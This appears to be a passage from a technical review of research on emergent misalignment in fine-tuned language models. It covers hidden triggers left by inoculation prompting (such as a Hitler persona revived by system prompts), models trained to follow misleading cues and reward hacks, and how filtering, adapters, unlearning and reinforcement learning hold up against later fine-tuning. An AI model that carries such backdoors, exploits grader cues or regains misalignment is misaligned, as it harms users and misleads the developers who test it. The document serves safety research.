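Dubiński and colleagues did not test a filter, so the points about filtering here are inferred from their results. A filter that misses some bad examples leaves a diluted dataset, and a low misalignment score on ordinary questions could then be misleading. In the earlier worked example, a filter that caught 21% of the bad examples left a dataset that was still about 4% bad, close to the 5% mixture in which they found triggered misalignment. A filter that caught 90% left about 0.5%, where the risk should be lower, though their experiments don't show how much lower.

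A real filter also differs from random dilution in that the bad examples it misses tend to be alike. If it catches crude harmful advice but misses harm in technical answers, the remaining bad examples will all be technical, and technical prompts could then trigger the unwanted behaviour.

Mixing in harmless data does not always hide a trait. A model trained on Epifano's mixture of equal parts bad medical advice and harmless chat still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 28.5% of the time. A trait learned from code may be easier to hide because code has a distinctive format, but the two experiments also used different models, which might explain the difference.

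One advantage of filtering is that the examples the filter caught show the developer which subjects and formats to test. Asking harmless questions in those formats would add little work to the ordinary tests. Mixing harmless examples into the data as a defence, as Kaczér and colleagues did, needs the same check because it is also a form of dilution, as Dubiński and colleagues point out.

### Triggers left by inoculation prompting

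Inoculation prompting gives every training example an obvious common feature, the inoculation prompt itself. Dubiński and colleagues tested several versions.

In the control dataset from the original insecure-code study, users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. Models trained on it had seemed aligned. When researchers put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4o barely changed, at 0.3%.

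In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on insecure code under a system prompt that called it malicious. It later misbehaved under several harmless system prompts, including instructions to be truthful or direct. The original model and a model trained on secure code did not misbehave under these prompts, so the inoculated training must have created the triggers.

The effect was strongest in an experiment with a hidden persona. The data mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 answers were all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. An inoculation prompt about role-playing suppressed this in nine of ten training runs. When the researchers restored the prompt, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. In models trained without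 inoculation, the same prompt had reduced the rate to zero. Prompts with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back, as did some that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt.

With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases restored the persona. Developers therefore can't assume they know all the triggers just because they wrote the prompt.

The rate of misaligned answers also depends on who wrote the training answers and whether they include reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When they restored this prompt at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data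 included the reasoning behind each false answer, and 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same data. These differences may help explain why inoculation prompting worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model writes both the reasoning and the answers.

#### Which prompts act as triggers

Similar wording is a poor guide to which prompts will bring a trait back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared it with similarity inside the model. For each test prompt t, they calculated

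similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the activation vector at one layer just before the model starts its answer, and μ is the average of the same vector over the inoculated training examples. A high value means the prompt puts the model in a state similar to its state during training.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of harmful advice with an inoculation prompt. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with an empty system prompt, and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Across a range of prompts, misalignment had a rank correlation of 0.89 with internal similarity and 0.67 with similarity of meaning, measured by a separate text model. When the suppressed trait was writing in capital letters, the two correlations were 0.90 and −0.24.

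A developer could use this measure to rank many possible triggers without generating and judging answers to each. The ranking would still miss any type of prompt that nobody thought to include. The results are only correlations, and Kwon and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the trait changed too.

Applying inoculation earlier does not avoid the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes models that learned to associate bad behaviour with an invented word during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Every tested prompt that contained the word increased misalignment. Negated versions of the prompt often did too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

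### Fixed training prompts as a confound

Removing the inoculation prompt at test time also makes the test conditions differ from those in training, and that difference alone can weaken a trait. Riché and Warncke (2026) investigated this in seven setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They trained models with fixed prompts unrelated to either of the two traits studied, such as a fact about a planet. In most of the setups with a clear result, training with at least one of these prompts weakened a trait when the prompt was absent at test time.

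An irrelevant prompt doesn't make the bad answers more probable, so it can't work the way inoculation is supposed to. Riché and Warncke attribute its effect to the model learning to show its new behaviour mainly when the fixed prompt is present. This can affect the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one.

Models trained on insecure code or on examples of reward hacking were noticeably less misaligned when the researchers trained them with one neutral system prompt (Qwen's default) and tested them with another.

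Riché and Warncke tried to separate this effect from true inoculation by replacing the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that the model had no fixed phrase to depend on. When the task was to learn French without also becoming playful, most of the French returned and playfulness rose only slightly. But with insecure code and reward hacks, most or all of the reduction in emergent misalignment disappeared. Rewording may also weaken inoculation itself, so they can't say how much of the original success came from the mismatch between training and test. Each condition had only one training run. In a setup that taught Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise more strongly.

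In the nine-setup comparison, plain fine-tuning and the inoculation adapters used the same generic system prompt in training and testing, but inoculation prompting changed the prompt between the two. On ordinary questions, this change may account for part of the suppression credited to inoculation prompting and part of its loss of the wanted trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues designed stratified inoculation prompting partly to reduce dependence on one prompt.

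Adapters also make training conditions differ from later use, because the frozen adapter is present only during training. In several setups, an adapter for an unrelated trait weakened both traits, much as an irrelevant prompt does. However, users cannot reattach the adapter, whereas they can type a prompt that was used in training.

### Trigger tests of inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues looked for triggers in the three setups they had chosen for that purpose, two teaching French and one teaching advertising. The unwanted trait was capital letters in one French setup and emergent misalignment in the other two setups. For each condition they sampled 40 answers to each of 48 questions, or 1,920 in total, under six categories of system prompt:

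| Category | Relation to the inoculation prompt or the task |
|---|---|
| None | No system prompt |
| Irrelevant | An unrelated role |
| Structure | The same sentence pattern with different content |
| Negated | An instruction not to show the trait |
| Keyword | Some of the same important words in a harmless sentence |
| In-domain | A harmless role connected with the subject of the training data |

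None of these prompts contains a request for the unwanted trait. The researchers used the first two categories as baselines and treated an increase in the trait under any of the other four as a sign of what they call a surprising backdoor.

Models trained with inoculation prompting showed such increases under all four categories. The researchers found no new triggers with the plain inoculation adapter. Keyword prompts produced a few more capital letters in one setup, but they did so in the original model too. The gated adapter left weak triggers in the capital-letters setup. The complementary-gated adapter left clear triggers in both French setups, though they were much weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

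The comparison favours adapters because Riché and colleagues chose setups in which inoculation prompting creates triggers. They also tested two of the other setups. Inoculation prompting left clear triggers in the financial advice setup but no clearly new ones in the poetic style setup, where both inoculation prompting and the plain adapter may have slightly strengthened an existing response to in-domain prompts.

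#### Correcting for the prompt's own effect

A prompt may increase the trait in any model, whether or not training has made it a trigger. Riché and colleagues suggest correcting for this:

trigger strength = [T(p) − T(n)] − [O(p) − O(n)]

A prompt's trigger strength is how much it raises the rate of the unwanted trait in the trained model, compared with a neutral prompt, minus how much it raises that rate in the original model. Suppose the trained model shows the trait 12% of the time with the prompt under test and 2% with a neutral prompt, while the original model shows it 5% and 1% of the time. The trigger strength is (12 − 2) − (5 − 1) = 6 percentage points.

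The researchers report the uncorrected rates and leave the comparison to the reader. They add that if a model trained on clean data shows the same increase, nobody should attribute the increase to inoculation.

#### Automated audit

Hand-written categories can miss triggers that nobody expects, so Riché and colleagues also ran an automated search in the two setups with emergent misalignment. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received descriptions of the trait and of the training subject, with instructions not to ask for either directly. It held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of four models: one trained with plain fine-tuning, one with inoculation prompting, one with the plain adapter and one with the gated adapter.

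The researchers kept the 50 user prompts that had produced the most concerning behaviour in each model and tested every model on the combined set. This made the test harder, because each model was also tested on the prompts that had worked best on the others. The prompts did not make the two adapter-trained models significantly more misaligned than the original model.

Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that the triggers are gone or greatly reduced. The search was short, and it varied the user's messages but not the system prompt, where earlier tests had found most triggers. It also left out the complementary-gated adapter, the variant most likely to have triggers.

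### Whether discarding the adapter removes the trigger

Riché and colleagues give a reason to expect fewer triggers from adapters. During training, the model may learn to show the unwanted trait only when the inoculation adapter is attached. Once the developer discards the adapter, users cannot reattach it through a prompt.

This rules out the adapter as a trigger, but the trait could still depend on something else in the training data, such as the subject or the format. Discarding the adapter is not enough to prevent triggers, since the gated variants left some even though the developer discards their adapters too. A partly closed gate leaves more of the trait for the task adapter to learn, and what it learns may depend on the prompt.

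Riché and colleagues found that directly asking for the unwanted trait could still elicit it after training with any of the inoculation adapters. The same requests worked less well after training on clean data. They do not count this response as a surprising backdoor, because the user has asked for the behaviour. Their working hypothesis is that any fine-tuning weakens a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

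That hypothesis explains why requests work on all the models, but not why they work less well after training on clean data. The flawed data must have changed the deployed weights in a way that clean data did not, even with the adapter attached. It may have taught the task adapter some of the trait, or it may have weakened refusals more than training on harmless answers does. Either way, the result falls short of the clean-data reference, which matters if users can write their own system prompts.

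Kwon and colleagues' findings suggest another possibility. An attached adapter changes the model's activations, and a prompt that asks for the same trait may change them in a similar direction. The prompt could then partly recreate the state in which the task adapter learned, without restoring any weights. This is speculative, but researchers could test it by measuring how closely each prompt reproduces the activations from training with the first adapter attached.

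### Misalignment measured inside inoculated models

Tests of behaviour can't easily distinguish a model that never learned a trait from one that learned it but isn't currently showing it. An August 2026 forum post reports an attempt to look inside inoculated models instead. Its author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, once without a system prompt and three times with different kinds of system prompt: one that called the model malicious, one that stated neutral facts, and a set of 2,500 rewordings of the malicious prompt.

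The misalignment direction here is the difference between the average activations of the misaligned model and those of the original. Removing this direction cut the misaligned model's misalignment rate from 24.9% to 3.9%. Removing a random direction reduced it only to 21.1%, so the chosen direction affects behaviour.

It also reflects things other than misalignment. A model trained on correct medical advice behaved well but had moved 61% of the way from the original model towards the misaligned one. The author therefore used this harmless model as a reference. On the resulting scale, 0 is the misaligned model's position and 1 is the harmless model's. To allow for the effect of the prompt itself, the author subtracted the activations of a reference model given the same prompt:

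| Measure | Malicious prompt in training | Neutral facts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Internal position without the prompt | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| Internal position with the prompt restored | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Misaligned answers without the prompt | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Misaligned answers with the prompt restored | 36.8% | 22.6% |
| Misaligned answers from the original model with the same prompt | 39.7% | 0.2% |

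Without their training prompts, both models looked less misaligned internally than the harmless reference. Restoring the prompts moved them about halfway back to the misaligned model. The model trained with thousands of rewordings showed a similar shift, from 1.32 to 0.52. This suggests that training had instilled part of the misalignment and made it depend on the prompt.

The answers do not fully support that conclusion. Given the malicious prompt, the original model misbehaved slightly more often than the inoculated model, so the 36.8% is not evidence of a new trigger. Without this comparison, the figure would look like hidden misalignment coming back. The model trained with neutral facts did have a new trigger, since the same facts had almost no effect on the original model. Four factual statements absent from its training also produced misaligned answers 17–24% of the time, whereas an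 instruction did not. Real system prompts often contain facts, such as the date or product details, so an irrelevant training prompt could be riskier than one that describes the bad behaviour.

The work covers one base model, one dataset and rank-1 adapters. The author planned the comparison of answers with restored prompts, but added the internal measurements with restored prompts and the tests on unseen facts after seeing earlier results. The author did not test inoculation adapters. Similar measurements on them would help show whether they prevent the misalignment from developing or leave some that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

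### Consistency training as a repair

A developer who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried this on models that had undergone inoculation prompting. They sampled 200 answers from each inoculated model without a system prompt. They then put the inoculation prompt back in front of the same questions and trained the model to give the same answers:

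loss = − log P(y | s, x)

Here x is the question, s is the inoculation prompt, and y is the model's answer to x alone. The method needs no newly written answers, because it uses the model's own good answers as training targets.

The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B after inoculated training on extreme-sports advice. Almost none of the answers were misaligned without the inoculation prompt, but 28.9–40.4% were misaligned with it, depending on the model. One pass of consistency training brought the rate with the prompt close to zero in all three models. Training instead on 200 ordinary instructions reduced it only partly, so additional training alone doesn't explain the result.

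The repair also worked on prompts that the researchers had not used in it. They tested 17, including generic prompts, paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and personas that implied the trait without stating it. For the sports models, misalignment was at most 3% under any paraphrase or persona. It was at most 4% for the models trained on medical advice and 2% for those trained on financial advice under every prompt except the strongest generic request for malice, which still had a noticeable effect.

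The main test used only five answers to each of eight questions, or 40 per model and condition. Even if none of 40 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. The reported gap also comes from comparing each model only with itself, so it may include misbehaviour that the prompt would cause in the original model.

Gautam and Shah describe inoculation prompting as a way to move bad behaviour out of the default context, where a later stage of training can then repair it. To do that, the developer needs to know the trigger. After inoculation prompting, the developer at least knows the original prompt, but after dilution or imperfect filtering there may be no obvious prompt to train against.

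The method also spreads whatever the model does without the trigger, good or bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven forms of consistency training on 108 models with deliberately trained faults. The training generally reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking but increased sycophancy. It could also weaken a wanted trait. If a model has learned to speak French mainly when the inoculation prompt is present, training it to answer as it would without the prompt will probably remove the French too.

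## Whether the behaviour returns under further training

After a model has passed its tests, its developer may fine-tune it for another task, and so may anyone who downloads it if its weights are open. Further training also helps show whether a method removed a trait or only suppressed it. If the trait was only suppressed, much of what produces it is still in the weights, so the model should relearn it from a few bad examples sooner than a model that never had it would learn it.

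Ordinary tests can miss this difference. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's token probabilities in both languages, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. When they fine-tuned both on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Because the outputs of all three matched before fine-tuning, the difference must have come from what the bilingual model's weights still held. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division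 instead of Korean.

### Two misbehaving models

He and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind for behavioural traits. They deliberately trained two sorts of misbehaving model, repaired them in several ways, and then trained the repaired models further.

The first sort follows cues. The researchers took 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions and added a cue pointing to a wrong option to 80% of them. A cue might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours option E, or a line of code that appears to come from the grading program. In the training answers, the reasoning starts normally, turns to the cue partway through and ends with the wrong option. The exploit rate is how often the model switches to the wrong option when the cue is added, counting only questions it answers correctly without the cue. Fine-tuning raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3% in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight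 OpenAI model, and from 19.8% to 71.9% in the smaller Qwen3-4B.

The second kind of model is GPT-OSS-20B fine-tuned on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from the original emergent misalignment study. It gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.5% of the time.

The cue-following model has an obvious fault, so its repair data consisted of 1,000 new questions with cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. The insecure-code model misbehaves without any particular cue. Its repair data consisted of 500 general questions, such as how to report tax fraud, with safe and helpful answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

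### How PEARL trains recovery

The simplest repair was supervised fine-tuning on the good answers. Another was gradient ascent, which raises the loss on bad examples. A third was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

He and colleagues also designed a method of their own, PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning). It extends GRPO with practice at recovering from a bad start:

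1. Before the repair, the misbehaving model answers each prompt 50 times, and the developer saves the bad answers.
2. During the repair, the developer cuts a saved answer at a random point and has the model continue from there several times. The model also writes some answers from scratch.
3. A judge scores only the text that the model has just written, and training changes only the probability of that text.

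For each starting point, the reinforcement of continuation i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that starting point. Suppose a saved answer to a bored user begins by recommending expired medicines. Of four continuations, one turns back to safe advice and gets a reward of 0.8, while the other three carry on and get −0.6 each. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.61, so the first continuation gets 1.73 and the others −0.58. Because each starting point has its own average, the easy prompts, where nearly every answer is already good, do not swamp the difficult ones.

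The method builds on an earlier finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A partly repaired model nearly always begins well, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives it little practice with answers that have begun badly. If later training brings the bad openings back, a model without that practice will probably continue in the same way.

Supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and PEARL all used rank-32 LoRA adapters here, so the experiment also tests adapters trained to undo a trait.

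### Further training on insecure code

To test durability, He and colleagues trained each repaired GPT-OSS-20B model on the insecure-code data again. They went through the 6,000 examples up to three times, or 18,000 examples in all. The table shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Before further training | After 2,000 bad examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
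| Original model, never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |
| Supervised fine-tuning from bad openings | 1.56% | 5.12% | 12.54% |
| Fine-tuning on secure code | 4.58% | 11.29% | 16.84% |
| Training to recognise its own writing | 5.23% | 14.12% | 25.68% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.28% | 9.41% | 14.09% |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.43% | 9.33% | 16.23% |
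| GRPO, with warm-up | 3.15% | 4.30% | 6.28% |
| PEARL, with warm-up | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.67% |

The warm-up is one pass of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning starts. Inoculation prompting is applied while the original model first learns from the insecure code, and all the other methods in the table repair the model afterwards.

Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO do about equally well in the first column, but after 18,000 bad examples the misalignment rate is more than twice as high with supervised fine-tuning as with GRPO. Showing the model bad openings does not by itself explain PEARL's durability, because the method in the third row used the same kind of openings, each followed by a fixed correction and a good answer, and lost most of its early advantage.

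The warm-up exaggerates PEARL's lead over GRPO. Without it, misalignment right after the repair was 0.25% with GRPO and 0.13% with PEARL. PEARL also generates up to three times as many answers per prompt. When both methods used 24 answers per prompt and no warm-up, misalignment after training on 18,000 bad examples was 1.50% with GRPO and 0.12% with PEARL. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning, and the bad openings add a smaller improvement. In a repeat on Qwen3-8B, misalignment with GRPO also stayed near or below 2%.

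GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also judged the final answers, so PEARL might only have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores well. However, three other judges also rated PEARL the most durable of the methods they compared, and none put its rate of unwanted behaviour above 0.5% after the full 18,000 examples. On 48 questions not used in the repair, the rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.0%.

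#### The model that had never been misaligned

The original model (first row of the table) became more misaligned than any of the repaired models, even though it had nothing to relearn. This does not fit the idea that a suppressed trait returns faster than a new one appears.

One possible reason is that training on 500 careful answers gives a model a resistance to misalignment that the original never had. Another is that the repaired models had already learned to write insecure code. If they kept that skill, they could predict the bad examples easily, so training on those examples changed the weights less. The inoculated model fits the second explanation, because it had learned to write insecure code but received no safety answers, and it also ended much less misaligned than the original. But the model trained to recognise its own writing had also learned to write insecure code, and its misalignment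 returned almost as fast as the original model acquired it.

A slow return is therefore weak evidence that a repair has erased a trait, since the trait would also return slowly if the repair had only made the model resist relearning it. A useful control would be to train the original model on the same 500 safety answers and then on the same bad examples. The distinction may matter less to a developer who only wants the trait not to return.

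### Further training on cues

The cue-following trait came back more easily. These are the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B, this time with no warm-up for GRPO or PEARL:

| Repair | Right after repair | After 2,000 of the original bad examples | After 6,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

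Gradient ascent did badly from the start. It left GPT-OSS-20B with an exploit rate of 44.7%. In Qwen3-4B the rate fell to 0.6%, but the model did not learn to choose the right option in place of the planted one. It answered only 0.7% of the cued questions correctly after the repair, compared with 9.7% before.

Qwen3-4B was also the case where supervised fine-tuning outlasted PEARL. After further training on 500 bad examples, both repairs had an exploit rate of about 7.5%, but after 2,000 the rate was much lower with supervised fine-tuning. He and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning benefits when the repair data target a specific cue. That can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-OSS-20B repairs used the same targeted data and PEARL lasted longer there.

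The harmless examples were mathematics and coding problems with worked reasoning. Training on them roughly doubled the exploit rate in GPT-OSS-20B, although none rewarded following a cue. The rates stayed well below the original model's 26.1%, so this training may have restored some of the model's usual tendency to rely on hints. In Qwen3-4B, the rate rose only from 3.9% to 4.5% after supervised fine-tuning and from 1.6% to 4.0% after PEARL.

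The same harmless training did not bring back the misalignment from insecure code. After the supervised repair, it reduced misalignment further, from 3.62% to 0.88%. For a developer who plans only ordinary fine-tuning, the return of this misalignment is therefore less of a worry than the return of a narrow habit that the original model already had to some degree.

How fast a trait returns can also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, mostly because of differences in answer length. When the lengths were equalised, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

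### Whether prevention lasts

Methods that act during training must keep working for as long as the developer trains on the flawed data. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalises the internal features through which misalignment first develops. It worked well for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with much longer training. The researchers then replaced some of the model's activations on the prompt with those of the original model. This reduced misalignment much more in earlier layers than in later ones, which suggests that the same behaviour now arose by another route, starting before the point where the penalty applied.

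An inoculation adapter supplies the unwanted trait during training instead of blocking it, so there is less pressure on the model to learn the trait by another route. But nobody seems to have tested whether this protection lasts. Riché and colleagues looked for triggers that elicit the trait but didn't test whether further training reactivates it, and a brief search found no study that trained a model further after discarding such an adapter.

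In the earlier two-word example, the deployed model had moved only about an eighth as far towards the bad answer as plain fine-tuning would have moved it, measured on the logarithmic scale that training works on. This suggests that later training on bad data would start slightly closer to the bad answer than it would with a model that had never seen such data. The example was simplified, so the estimate could be far off.

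The search found no durability test of subtracted adapters either, and *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists the robustness of weight subtraction as an open question. The removal may not last, because subtraction moves the weights away from the trait in a straight line, and further training on bad data can move them back along it. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains in the same way why later fine-tuning undermines the unlearning method NPO. Fine-tuning pulled the total weight change away from the direction in which NPO had moved the weights. A version that also trained the model to keep its unlearning stable under fine-tuning held that direction better. These experiments concerned hazardous knowledge rather than a trait. For behaviour, the closest evidence is Fu and Gao's finding that further training easily restored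 a planted behaviour after they had removed a direction from an adapter's weights.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. A researcher could train three models on the same bad examples (one with a discarded adapter, one with a subtracted adapter, and the clean-data reference) and count how many examples each needs before the trait returns.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

For knowledge, there is good evidence that the effects of filtering withstand further training better than those of unlearning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving all other knowledge, including biology. They compared three kinds of filtering by pretraining models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Document filtering removed whole documents. Loss masking left medical words in the text but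 did not train the model to predict them. Token removal replaced those words with a placeholder, which also kept them out of the model's input.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did. In the largest models, token filtering reduced medical ability to the level an unfiltered model reaches with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

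The researchers then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. For comparison, they applied the unlearning method RMU to an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took the fewest tokens:

| Method | Tokens needed to undo it, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

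Before this fine-tuning, RMU had looked the most effective because its model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. Its loss on that text fell steeply almost as soon as the fine-tuning began. RMU was also relatively less durable in larger models.

Masking harmful passages in fine-tuning data may be less durable than removing them, because the model still processes the masked passages and may form representations of them that make later learning easier. Document filtering was only modestly more durable than RMU. Shilov and colleagues found a larger advantage for filtering in their biology experiment, but with a much smaller model.

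#### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering at a larger scale. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological threats. They first used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The stronger version of the filter dropped every document with at least two of these keywords, about 8% of the pretraining data. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored some. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

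The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains LoRA adapters on a finished model. The adapters keep the model's activations on harmless text close to their original values and turn its activations on harmful text at right angles to their original direction. This comparison makes circuit breaking one of the few adapter methods with a published durability test, although the target was knowledge rather than behaviour.

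Filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well in ordinary tests, but filtering held up better when the researchers fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models repaired after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

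Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering, which was that it interfered with the model's ability to answer questions about the subject even when the prompt included the relevant passage. A filtered model could still answer these questions. Combining the two methods helped against several kinds of attack, but no model withstood being fine-tuned and then asked questions with the answer in the prompt.

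### Whether durable filtering carries over to traits

Removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data does not remove a model's ability to produce most unwanted behaviours, such as reckless advice and flattery, because the pretraining data already contains many examples of them. Fine-tuning on bad data mainly makes the model more likely to produce them. Knowledge of a rare virus is different because it comes from a small number of documents, and a model that was never trained on them cannot work out the details.

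O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models from another team, one of them pretrained without toxic and harmful text, on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. Versions of the filtered model were only slightly harder to train into compliance than the unfiltered ones, and they were considerably more susceptible to a few examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. From these results, the researchers suggest that filtering gives lasting protection against precise knowledge but not against tendencies that need only a certain style of response. The models had 1.7 billion parameters, so larger ones may differ.

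The insecure-code experiment supports the same conclusion. A perfect filter would have removed all the insecure code from the fine-tuning data and left GPT-OSS-20B unchanged. That original model was 13.31% misaligned after training on only 2,000 bad examples, so filtering would not have stopped it from quickly learning the behaviour later. A clean-data reference might resist further training somewhat better, but only because it also trains on good answers.

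Some traits in fine-tuning behave more like knowledge. The cipher that Riché and colleagues used as an unwanted trait was new to the model, which learned it poorly even from 50,000 examples. Bringing it back after perfect filtering would take a lot of data. It therefore helps a developer to know how many examples the original model needs to learn the trait. If a few hundred are enough, filtering offers little protection against later training, even if it works well at release.

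### Unlearning followed by distillation

Filtering requires labels for the whole training set and a new training run. Lee and colleagues looked for a less demanding way to get the same durability. They had observed that a model with random weights can learn to match another model's outputs without picking up behaviour hidden in that model's weights. They therefore applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the result by training a student model to match its token probabilities. When the student started from random weights, it resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

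Training a student from nothing is expensive. The full method, UNDO (for "unlearn, noise, distil on outputs"), starts instead from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the original weights to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a random number multiplied by 0.06. Distillation then repairs the copy until it performs at least 95% as well as the unlearned model on the material it should keep, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

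More damage made the removal more durable but took more compute to repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the distillation can use unlabelled text. The choice of α mattered much more than the choice of β.

The results were weaker on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, from which UNDO was used to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. UNDO slowed relearning in every case, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by almost five points on average, and some other methods balanced resistance to relearning with general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since the distillation used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. UNDO also depends on thorough unlearning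 in its first step. When some ability to multiply and divide remained after that step, the student relearned those skills faster.

For traits that a model can pick up from a few examples, UNDO has the same limitation as filtering. It could remove the student's head start in relearning recklessness, but it would not make the student slower to learn it than a model that had never been reckless. Distillation also carries a risk of subliminal learning, because a damaged copy still shares part of its weights with the model it imitates. Damaging the copy more should reduce that risk, but for a fault learned from a few thousand fine-tuning examples, fine-tuning the original model again on better data would usually take less compute.
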